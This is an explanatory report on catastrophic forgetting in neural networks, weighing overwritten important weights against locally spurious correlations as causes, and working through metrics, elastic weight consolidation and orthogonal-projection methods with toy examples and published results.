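# Catastrophic Forgetting: Overwritten Weights and Misleading Correlations as Causes of Lost Accuracy

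## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what is in dispute about its cause?

Catastrophic forgetting is an artificial neural network's large loss of performance on earlier tasks after it trains on later ones. A network that tells cars from bikes almost without error may do little better than guessing at that task after further training on buses and trams. The problem arises in continual learning, where one model trains on a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier ones. Psychologists described it in 1989, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts learning without forgetting among the field's major unresolved challenges. The problem is also expensive, because training a finished network on new data alone damages its earlier abilities. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*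 (2024) that companies therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, on old and new data together.

### Why new training can undo old learning

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. A picture goes in as a list of pixel values, layer after layer of simple arithmetic combines these with the weights, and a score for each possible label comes out. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. The loss is a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct ones on a set of labelled examples, and training lowers it in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It then moves all the weights slightly the other way:

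w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. During training on buses and trams, L is calculated only from pictures of buses and trams. A weight that matters for recognising bikes is therefore adjusted only to reduce the loss on those pictures, even if the change makes the network worse at recognising bikes.

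A toy network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the effect. Both weights start at zero. The network's score for an old picture is a + b, its score for a new picture is a alone, and the correct score is 2 in both cases. Training on the old picture minimises the squared error (a + b − 2)². Both weights have the same gradient, so they rise together and stop at a = b = 1. Training then switches to the new picture, whose loss is (a − 2)². The gradient for a is 2(a − 2) = −2, so a step with learning rate η = 0.1 moves a from 1 to 1.2. The loss on the new picture falls from 1 to 0.64, while the loss on the old picture, which is no longer used in training, rises from 0 to 0.04. When training ends, a is 2 and b is still 1, so the old picture gets a score of 3 instead of 2.

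Yet a = 2 and b = 0 would have fit both pictures perfectly. Training on both together finds this solution, but training on one after the other misses it because b does not appear in (a − 2)² and so never changes. Similarly, Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi note that a real network that forgets its first task under sequential training can learn both tasks when their examples alternate, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

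### The first experiments

Researchers expected some interference of this kind from the beginning. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that it would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for new material might mostly cancel out in their effect on the old. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with simple sums. They trained a network on the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had learned them thoroughly, then on the 17 "twos" facts. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the new ones. After five more trials they fell to 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none right.

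The word "catastrophic" comes from a comparison with people. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a task modelled on this one, it lost the first list abruptly.

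Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks meant to model human recognition. The networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones also either declined or rose and fell irregularly as learning went on. Ratcliff tried several variants of the model, including one that already held a learned memory, but none solved these problems.

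These early tests used a strict criterion, under which a pattern counted as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring how long the network took to relearn the old material instead. They found that a network that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, so a score of zero on the strict test did not show how much had been lost. French adds that later work found cases where the forgetting was more severe.

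Interest in catastrophic forgetting lapsed for some years and returned with deep learning. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) compared training methods on pairs of similar and dissimilar tasks. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, consistently gave the best trade-off between staying accurate on the old task and learning the new one, though it did not remove the trade-off.

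### Tasks, heads and replay

How bad the forgetting looks depends a good deal on the test setup. Suppose the vehicle network learns three tasks in order: cars and bikes, then buses and trams, then boats and planes. This is class-incremental learning, in which each task brings new classes and the model must finally choose among all six. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the kind of input changes, for example from cars and bikes by daylight to cars and bikes at night, then in snow. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) also describes task-incremental learning, where it is always clear which task a picture belongs to. A separate network for each task would then prevent forgetting entirely, so the challenge is to make the tasks help one another.

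A network's "head" is the group of outputs from which it picks its answer. Separate-head evaluation (called "multi-head" in many papers) restricts the choice to the classes of a known task, so a picture from the first task can only be labeled car or bike. Single-head evaluation offers every class seen so far. The same weights can give very different accuracies in the two tests. Even random guessing scores 50% with two options and about 17% with six.

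Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, prefer the single-head test as more practical, because using separate heads requires knowing at test time which task each example belongs to. If each task had only one class, naming the task would give away the answer. The single-head test is also much harder, because the network has to tell cars from buses without having trained on the two together. The number of options also grows with every task, so some of a fall in single-head accuracy may come from the added difficulty rather than forgetting.

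Replay, the most widely used remedy, mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. For example, the vehicle network might keep a hundred pictures of cars and bikes and train on them alongside the buses and trams. L then includes the loss on the old pictures, which discourages weight changes that would raise it. Joint training is the extreme case and uses the data of all tasks at once. Because it gives up the sequential condition, researchers use it mainly as an upper baseline, to estimate how well the same network could do if the tasks did not arrive in order. Sequential training with no countermeasure is the lower baseline.

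### Measuring the loss

Chaudhry and colleagues use a(k, j) to denote the accuracy on test examples of task j after training on tasks 1 to k. The following separate-head accuracies for the vehicle network are invented.

| After training on | Cars and bikes | Buses and trams | Boats and planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | – | – |
| Task 2 | 94% | 88% | – |
| Task 3 | 60% | 70% | 92% |

Average accuracy after task k is the mean of row k:

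A(k) = [a(k, 1) + … + a(k, k)] / k

After the third task it is (60 + 70 + 92) / 3 = 74%. The forgetting measure for an earlier task j is the best accuracy the model ever had on it before the latest round of training, minus its accuracy now:

f(j, k) = max a(l, j) − a(k, j), with l running over the earlier stages

For cars and bikes this gives 94 − 60 = 34 points, and for buses and trams 88 − 70 = 18. The average over the earlier tasks is 26 points.

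*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced an older measure, backward transfer. It subtracts the accuracy on each earlier task right after the model learned it from the final accuracy on that task, then averages the results, so a loss is negative. In the table, it is [(60 − 90) + (70 − 88)] / 2 = −24 points. This differs in size from the forgetting measure because training on buses and trams first raised accuracy on cars and bikes from 90% to 94%, and only the forgetting measure includes the later loss of that gain.

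Average accuracy alone can mislead. A model that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as one that scores 100% on the first and then fails to learn the second at all. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure "intransigence", the gap in accuracy on the newest task between a model trained on the tasks jointly and one trained on them in sequence.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks, one after another, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, final average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, accuracy fell to 43% and backward transfer to −40 points. The network had learned each task better but then lost far more of what it learned. A network trained on examples from all 20 tasks in shuffled order reached 83% accuracy with one pass and 89% with five.

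### Two explanations for the same fall

All these measures are differences and averages of accuracies and do not include the weights. A fall of 34 points can have more than one cause.

Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, starts from the familiar problem that machine learning models can rely on spurious correlations. If every car in the training pictures is red and every bike is white, a network can classify all of them correctly by colour alone. A network that does this will fail on test pictures where colour and vehicle no longer go together. Colour is called a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data.

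Learning in sequence creates more chances for this. Suppose the second task contains red buses and green trams. Colour identifies the class perfectly within each task but not across both, because a red vehicle may be a car or a bus (Lesort calls such a feature locally spurious). In a single-head test, a red car now gets a high score as both a car and a bus, and some cars are classified as buses. Accuracy on the first task has dropped, and this could happen even if none of the weights behind the car and bike scores had changed since that task.

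The common account of catastrophic forgetting is that a network trained on new tasks "tends to overwrite its representations of previous tasks" (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026). Much research therefore tries to protect important weights, meaning those whose change would strongly alter the model's outputs or loss on an earlier task. Elastic weight consolidation, for instance, penalises changes to them. Lesort objects that the literature often equates catastrophic forgetting with changes to important weights, whereas spurious correlations can lower performance without any such change. The shorter *Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2023) treats both as causes and assigns locally spurious features "a major role" in the drop in performance. The size of that role matters in practice, because protecting important weights preserves a mistake if they encode a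 spurious correlation such as "red means car" rather than a useful feature such as the shape of a bike.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) raises a related doubt that goes back to the early relearning experiments. It argues that accuracy figures don't distinguish between a network losing access to what it learned and the learned representations being destroyed.

In this report, therefore, "catastrophic forgetting", or "forgetting" for short, means the observed loss of performance, whatever its cause. Usage elsewhere varies. Lesort, for example, generally uses the term for only one cause of this loss and lists spurious features as another.

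## Why is forgetting usually blamed on changes to important weights?

Blaming forgetting on important weights requires a way to measure importance, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) provided in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They argue that forgetting occurs because weights "important for task A are changed to meet the objectives of task B". Their method, elastic weight consolidation, makes those weights harder to change and leaves the others nearly free to change. It has become one of the most popular methods in continual learning, according to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025).

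### From a probability to a penalty

In a large network many settings of the weights perform equally well, so a good solution for the new task probably exists close to the old one. The question is which weights may move to reach it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues answer it by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Write A for the old task's data and B for the new task's. If the two sets are independent, Bayes' rule gives

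log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) + constant

The term log p(B | w) is the new task's loss with its sign reversed, so ordinary training already increases it. The other term, log p(w | A), is the log of the posterior after the first task, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights is given the old data. The posterior contains everything the old data can contribute, so training with an exact copy of it could find the best weights for both tasks without the old pictures.

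Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so elastic weight consolidation approximates it. Training on the first task ends at weights w*, which sit at or near a peak of the posterior. The slope at a peak is zero, and close to it the curve looks like an upside-down parabola:

log p(w | A) ≈ constant − ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)(wⱼ − wⱼ*)

This is the logarithm of a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on w*. The numbers Hᵢⱼ are second derivatives of the old loss, and they give how sharply it bends when weights i and j change together. There is one for every pair of weights, which for a million weights means a trillion numbers. The method therefore keeps only the diagonal, the entries where i = j, and estimates each of them by a quantity Fᵢ called the diagonal Fisher information. With the signs reversed, finding the most probable weights becomes minimising

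L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Each term in the sum acts like a spring with stiffness Fᵢ that pulls one weight back towards its old value. The derivation implies λ = 1, but researchers tune λ to set how much the old task matters relative to the new one. A third task adds another set of these terms.

To get Fᵢ, one takes the old inputs x and labels y drawn from the network's own predictions, and averages the square of a derivative:

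Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, w) / ∂wᵢ)², calculated at w*

The Fisher information for a weight is the average, over examples, of the squared derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to that weight. If raising a weight by 0.01 changes the log-probability by 0.03, the derivative is 3 and the example contributes 9 to the average. A weight whose derivative is 0.1 contributes 0.01. The Fisher information works well as a measure of importance because it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, needs only first derivatives, and is never negative, so a penalty scaled by it never pushes a weight away from its old value.

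### Why direction matters more than distance

Two weights are enough to show what the penalty does. Suppose the old loss is

L_A = ½[10(w₁ − 1)² + 0.1(w₂ − 1)²]

Training on the old task has ended at its minimum, (1, 1). Each weight's importance is the second derivative of the old task's loss, which is 10 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₂. The new task's loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)², which is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 4. Its gradient is the same for both weights, so plain gradient descent raises them equally and stops at (2, 2). The old task's loss there is ½(10 + 0.1) = 5.05.

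When the importance-weighted penalty is added with a very small λ, the new task still fixes the sum of the weights at almost exactly 4, but the penalty determines how they share the rise of 2. The penalty is smallest when 10 times the rise in w₁ equals 0.1 times the rise in w₂, so w₂ rises a hundred times as much as w₁. Training ends at about (1.02, 2.98), with an old loss of 0.198. That is about 1/25 of the old loss after plain descent, although the weights have moved farther from their starting point (1.98 against 1.41).

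Springs of equal stiffness cannot do this. Both weights would rise equally, and they would have to stop near (1.2, 1.2) to keep the old loss down to 0.198. Their sum would then be 2.4 instead of 4, leaving the new task mostly unlearned.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. They trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each of which applied a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. Under plain gradient descent, learning the second task ruined performance on the first. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting a good deal, but the network could no longer learn the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it did well on both. They also trained networks on ten Atari games in turn. A game played at human level or better scored 1, and plain training never got the total above 1. Elastic weight consolidation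 let one network play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have.

The comparison with equal springs is evidence about cause because it varies which weights the penalty holds in place. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports a similar result on task-incremental benchmarks, where scaling the penalty separately for each weight worked significantly better than not scaling it. But the paper tested only task-incremental learning, because earlier research had found that elastic weight consolidation did poorly at domain- and class-incremental learning. Those failures could mean either that the method measures importance badly or that much of the lost accuracy in these settings does not come from changes to important weights.

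### What the diagonal leaves out

An experiment by Kirkpatrick and colleagues shows that Fisher information is only a rough measure of how much a weight matters. They trained a network on a single game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the measure does pick out weights that matter. They then added noise only to weights that the measure rated as having no effect. This should have done no harm, but it hurt the score as much as the noise that mostly spared the high-Fisher weights, so some of the weights rated as having no effect do matter.

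The diagonal also fails to capture weights that matter in combination. In the toy network from the previous section, the score for the old picture was a + b, training on it ended at a = b = 1, and the new picture needed a = 2. The ideal solution is a = 2 and b = 0, which keeps the old picture's score at 2. Elastic weight consolidation cannot reach this solution because it penalizes changes to either weight equally, and the penalty on b keeps b at 1. With a small λ, the network ends up close to (2, 1) and gives the old picture a score of about 3, just as it would with no penalty. The full matrix H would give a penalty proportional to (a + b − 2)², which is zero at the ideal solution. The orthogonal-projection methods in the next section protect combinations of this kind.

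Calculating Fᵢ exactly requires averaging over every possible label, which is slow when there are many, so programmers take shortcuts. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* found that papers rarely describe which shortcut was used, that several versions circulate online, and that a different choice would probably improve many published results. A poor score for elastic weight consolidation may therefore be due as much to the implementation as to the method itself.

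### Important for what?

Other methods keep the springs but set their stiffness differently. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduced synaptic intelligence, which measures importance throughout training, whereas elastic weight consolidation measures it only at the point where training ended. At every step, synaptic intelligence multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's movement to get that weight's share of the fall in loss. It adds up these shares and, at the end of training, divides each weight's total by the square of the distance the weight has moved. If both weights in the example had started at 0 and moved to 1, w₁ would have lowered the old loss by 5 and w₂ by 0.05. Their importances would be 5 and 0.05, the same 100 to 1 ratio as their second derivatives.

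*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) estimates a weight's importance from the network's output instead of the loss. It measures how much the output changes when the weight changes slightly, and averages the size of that effect over a set of inputs. This needs no labels, so any images can be used, including ones the network is given only after training.

These measures mostly agree. Kutalev (2022), in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, calculated all three for the same small network on shuffled-digit tasks and found correlations above 0.75. A fourth measure, which adds up the signal that passes through each weight, prevented forgetting about as well, but its correlation with the others ranged from about 0.6 in the first layer to below zero in the last. Kutalev does not explain this result, but it suggests caution,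 because a penalty can work without proving that its measure has found the weights responsible for the old task.

All of these measures are also averages over a set of data, and a weight can be important for one set and useless for another. Aljundi and colleagues showed this with a network that learned eight picture-recognition tasks in turn, beginning with flowers. They measured importance only on pictures of one species, the Krishna Kamal flower. By the end, the network had lost 2% accuracy on that species but 8% on the flower task as a whole. It reached 84% on the last task, compared with 69% when importance was measured on the usual data, because the penalty left more of the network free to change.

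So calling a weight "important" always means that it is important for particular inputs, by a particular measure. In the earlier example of the red cars, weights that respond to red would also count as important.

### Does the size of the change predict forgetting?

If changes to weights cause forgetting, one might expect larger changes to cause more of it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) checked this in *RL's Razor*, which investigates why language models forget less when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning (from rewards for their own correct answers) than by supervised learning (from given answers).

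For the test, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothes. The digit task was to tell even from odd, so any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. Networks with quite different output probabilities could therefore all be perfectly accurate. Using many training runs, they fitted a curve to predict the amount of forgetting from each of several measures of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

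| What changed during training on digits | R² |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities on digits (forward KL divergence) | 0.96 |
| Weights, squared changes scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

The sum of absolute changes was the worst predictor in the list. This fits the two-weight example, where the longer move did far less harm. The measure that scaled changes by each weight's importance for the old task was a better predictor, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable because one uses squares and the other absolute values.

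The best predictor, KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives "2" and "4" a probability of 0.5 each, and the retrained network gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both networks are always right under the even-or-odd rule, since 2 and 4 are both even, but the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. The divergence is computed only on digits, the new task, yet it surprisingly predicts the loss of accuracy on clothes. The fit was looser in language models, with an R² of 0.71.

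A high R² shows only a correlation, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the training targets directly. They worked out which digit labels would give full accuracy with the smallest possible divergence from the original network, and used these for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the choice of training targets does affect forgetting. A network's output for a given picture can change only if its weights do, so the divergence is better seen as a summary of what the weight changes did than as a rival cause. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why a large divergence on the new task should damage the old one.

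### Undoing the changes

Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* by reversing some of the weight changes to see whether the old ability returned.

The weights between two layers form a matrix, or table of numbers, which can be split into "modes". Each mode picks out one pattern in the layer's input, multiplies it by a strength and adds one pattern to the output. In an untrained network with random weights, nearly all the strengths fall within a band that random matrix theory predicts. Training pushes some strengths out of this band. Kallel and colleagues call the modes with strengths outside the band the spectral edge and the rest the bulk.

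They trained three networks on four tasks each, without replay and with five random starts. A small network learned robot-arm skills, the image classifier ResNet-18 learned four groups of 25 classes, and the language model GPT-2 learned English, mathematics, code and German. After each task, they removed the part of the latest weight change that involved edge modes and measured the loss on every task so far. As a control, they instead removed the part that involved an equal number of random bulk modes.

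Removing the edge part damaged the task the network had just learned, but it lowered the loss on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. The control restored far less. Changes at the edge tend to be larger, which might have explained the difference. When both removals were scaled to the same size, removing the edge part still helped earlier tasks in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

They then blocked edge changes during training. They measured forgetting as the later rise in a task's loss, as a share of the drop when the network first learned it. In ResNet-18, blocking edge changes reduced forgetting from 54% to 28%, with very little harm to performance on the new tasks. Blocking the same number of bulk modes reduced it only to 51%. The effect of blocking edge changes was weaker in GPT-2, where forgetting fell from 65% to 59%.

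Because these are interventions, they show that particular weight changes caused part of the forgetting, at least in these networks. However, about half the forgetting in ResNet-18 remained, and most of it in GPT-2. Kallel and colleagues note that changes outside the protected modes can still alter the signals that old tasks depend on. The image and robot networks also had a separate head for each task, so the tests could not detect errors that arise when a network must choose between the classes of different tasks.

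Most of the old modes also survived. After the fourth task, 97% of the edge modes from the first task were still at the edge in ResNet-18, and 81% in GPT-2. Before training on a new task began, its inputs already produced much stronger responses in the edge than in the bulk. New learning thus seems to reuse the patterns the old tasks built and change how they connect, which is less damaging than "overwriting" suggests.

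### What happens to the features

Two other studies from 2026 look at the signals inside the network instead of the weights. Both assume that a network represents a feature, such as "yellow" or "curved", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Each feature can be drawn as an arrow whose direction identifies the feature and whose length shows how strongly the layer represents it.

In Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, forgetting comes down to rotating and rescaling these arrows. An arrow may turn towards another, so that the two features get mixed up (overlap), or it may shrink (fading). Both can reduce a feature's capacity, a number between 0 and 1 for how cleanly later layers can read it:

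Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

Here φᵢ is the arrow for feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Two arrows of length 1 at a right angle each have a capacity of 1. At 60 degrees, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If one of them then shrinks to half its length, its own capacity falls to 0.5. An arrow can also move without losing capacity, so that later layers read the feature from the wrong direction (readout misalignment). This damage is repairable because the information is still there.

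Masip and colleagues use a simplified model to derive when each feature is at risk of being forgotten. If the new task never activates a feature, the vector that represents it gets no gradient and doesn't change, unless the training method uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights. Features are most at risk when they are active in both tasks but linked to a different answer in each.

They then followed the features of a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, as it learned five pairs of classes with separate heads. Overlap hardly changed, but the arrows for important old features shrank. To test whether misalignment caused the lost accuracy, they built a new readout for each old task that pointed at the current positions of its features. Accuracy recovered for the first task but barely for the others, which suggests that fading caused the remaining loss. This conclusion is tentative because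 the tool only approximates the features, so the repair might also have failed because of errors in locating them. Nobody has yet reversed the fading to see whether accuracy comes back, and Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary. They found more overlap in a class-incremental version of the test.

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, generated artificial data from a known list of features so that they didn't have to locate the features themselves. They trained a network on one task after another, with replay, and included a layer too narrow to give each feature its own direction. They tracked the length of the vector representing each feature and its overlap with the others, and fitted an equation for how fast the length changed. The steepest losses occurred in features that were both weak and heavily overlapped, whereas strong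 features persisted even when they shared their direction with many others.

If this holds more widely, overlap alone is a poor warning sign. But the finding is a relationship fitted in an artificial setting where no two tasks share features, and the fitted terms varied between runs. It is also about the length of arrows, which Wasilewski and colleagues did not link to accuracy. They varied how many features were active at once, which changed both strength and overlap, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

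## How does orthogonal projection protect what was learned before?

Orthogonal projection removes from each weight update the part that would change the network's outputs on earlier tasks. It lets every weight change but blocks certain combinations of changes, whereas elastic weight consolidation makes individual weights harder to change. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version.

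### An example with two weights

Suppose a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned the weights w = (1, 0) from one old input, (1, 0), with target 1. The new input is (1, 1) with target 2, but the model currently outputs 1 for it.

The new loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and its gradient at the start is (−1, −1). Plain gradient descent therefore raises both weights equally until they add to 2, ending at (1.5, 0.5). The model then gives the correct output for the new input, but it outputs 1.5 instead of 1 for the old one.

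Avoiding this requires knowing which weight changes affect the old answer. The gradient of the old output with respect to the weights shows this. For a linear model, that gradient is the old input, (1, 0), so changing w₁ alters the old answer and changing w₂ does not. Projection splits the new gradient into (−1, 0), which is parallel to the old input, and (0, −1), which is perpendicular to it. It discards the first part and uses the second for gradient descent. Only w₂ rises, and training ends at weights (1, 1), where the model still outputs 1 for the old input and now outputs 2 for the new one.

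Elastic weight consolidation would also find this solution, because the sensitive direction here lies along a single weight. In the earlier toy network, the sensitive direction involves both weights. The old picture's score was a + b, whose gradient is (1, 1), and training on that picture ended at a = b = 1. At that point, the new picture's loss, (a − 2)², has the gradient (−2, 0). Projection removes the part along (1, 1), which is (−1, −1), and leaves (−1, 1). Descent then raises a and lowers b by the same amount until a = 2 and b = 0, which fits both pictures.

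### The full procedure

In a real network, training on the first task proceeds as usual and ends at weights w*. The computer then takes a sample of the old examples (200 per task in the digit experiments). For each example x, it calculates ∇f(x; w*), the gradient of the score f that the network gives the correct class. Each gradient has one entry for every weight.

The gradients usually overlap, so subtracting each one's share from an update would remove some parts twice. The Gram–Schmidt procedure prevents this by turning them into a set of directions at right angles to one another. It keeps the first gradient as v₁, removes from the second its part along v₁ and keeps the rest as v₂, and so on:

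vᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ; w*) − Σⱼ projⱼ(∇f(xᵢ; w*)), with j running from 1 to i − 1

Here projⱼ(u) = [(u · vⱼ)/(vⱼ · vⱼ)] vⱼ is the part of u that lies along vⱼ. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (1, 0) and (0, 1).

During the next task, the computer calculates the loss gradient g at each step, removes its part along every stored direction, and moves the weights by what remains:

g̃ = g − Σᵢ projᵢ(g)

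w ← w − ηg̃

When that task ends, the gradients of its outputs join the stored set.

Removing part of the gradient might seem to risk making the new task worse, but Farajtabar and colleagues prove that it does not. For a small step, the new loss changes by about −η(g̃ · g). Write g as g̃ + p, where p is the part removed. Since p is a combination of stored directions and g̃ is at a right angle to all of them, g̃ · p = 0. Therefore

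g̃ · g = g̃ · g̃ + g̃ · p = ‖g̃‖²

and the loss changes by about −η‖g̃‖², which is never positive. A small enough step lowers the new loss unless g̃ is zero, in which case, as *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) puts it, "taking no step is the compatible outcome". The proof covers single steps and does not promise that training will end at a good solution for the new task.

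### Why it stores gradients of outputs

Several other methods use gradients of the old loss. The trouble with these is that they shrink as the network learns. By the chain rule, the loss gradient for one example is

∇L = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇fₖ

where pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the factor for that class is −0.001 and the other factors add up to 0.001. The loss gradient nearly vanishes on the examples the network has learned best, although a change of weights could still ruin them. In the linear example, the old loss gradient at w = (1, 0) is exactly zero and gives no direction to protect, while the output gradient is still (1, 0).

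Like a penalty on important weights, projection also preserves outputs that rest on a spurious feature.

### The 2019 experiments

Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five shuffled-digit tasks, one after another. They compared projection with elastic weight consolidation and with A-GEM, which stores old examples and adjusts the new gradient only when following it would raise the average loss on those examples. The table shows accuracies after all five tasks.

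| Method | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 60.6% | 92.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 64.5% | 93.0% |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 93.9% |
| Joint training | 93.2% | 88.4% |

Projection closed more than half the accuracy gap between plain and joint training on the first task, with no loss of accuracy on the fifth. But it did not eliminate forgetting, and A-GEM kept more accuracy on the first task by storing real examples.

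The ranking changed on other tests, where projection did better than A-GEM. When each task rotated the digits by a further 10 degrees, first-task accuracy was 75.6% with projection and 72.6% with A-GEM. When each task contained two different digits and had its own head, first-task accuracy was 98.6% with projection and 92.9% with A-GEM. All the methods, including projection, did much worse on very dissimilar tasks, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

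### Protecting the inputs to each layer

A second family of methods works layer by layer. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If training changes the matrix by ΔW, the result becomes Wx + ΔWx, so the layer's output stays the same whenever ΔWx = 0. If this holds for an old input in every layer, the network's final output for that input cannot change. This result is exact for updates of any size, whereas orthogonal gradient descent relies on small steps.

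Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, built orthogonal weights modification on this idea. The method multiplies each update by a matrix P that cancels its effect on old inputs. *Generative Feature Replay with Orthogonal Weight Modification for Continual Learning* (2020) gives the matrix as

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, the columns of A are the old inputs, and α is a small constant that guards against noise. With the single old input (1, 0) and α = 0.01, P lets through about 1% of a change to w₁ and all of a change to w₂. The computer can update P as new inputs arrive, so it does not have to store the old ones.

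Zeng and colleagues used orthogonal projection to teach a classifier the 1,000 ImageNet categories one after another. It reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for joint training and 4.3% for plain sequential training. On 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, the corresponding figures were 93.5%, 97.5% and 35.9%. These results are impressive for single-head tests, but only the classifier learned in sequence, using features from a pretrained network.

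Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) found in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* that the method did far worse when a whole image network learned tasks in sequence. On ten tasks from the CIFAR-100 image dataset, it reached 50.9% accuracy with a backward transfer of −30 points. Their own method, gradient projection memory, reached 72.5% with a backward transfer of about zero.

Gradient projection memory starts from the fact that a layer's loss gradient for one example is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the input x, so the inputs determine which directions the gradients can take. After each task, the method passes a sample of examples through the network and records what enters each layer. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of the squared length of these inputs. The method keeps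 just enough directions to reach a threshold, such as 95% or 99%, and stores them as the columns of a matrix M. Later gradients lose their part along those directions:

∇L ← ∇L − ∇L MMᵀ

A higher threshold protects more of the old task but leaves less room for the new one. On ten shuffled-digit tasks, gradient projection memory averaged 93.9% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for orthogonal gradient descent, and used about 400 times less memory.

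Joint training still scored 79.6% on the CIFAR-100 tasks, seven points above gradient projection memory. Backward transfer was about zero, so forgetting cannot explain the gap. The sequentially trained network must have learned the tasks less well when it first trained on them.

### Changing what counts as a right angle

*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) measures weight changes using the Fisher information matrix F, instead of ordinary geometry, which treats equal changes in any two weights as equally large. A small update u then has squared length uᵀFu, which is roughly twice the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after the update. Two updates u and v are orthogonal when uᵀFv = 0.

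The method did better than orthogonal gradient descent on four of five benchmarks: rotated digits, split digits, and two sets of CIFAR pictures. It did poorly on the fifth, shuffled digits. It also took 40% to 80% longer to train than either orthogonal gradient descent or elastic weight consolidation. For speed, it uses only the diagonal of F, as elastic weight consolidation does.

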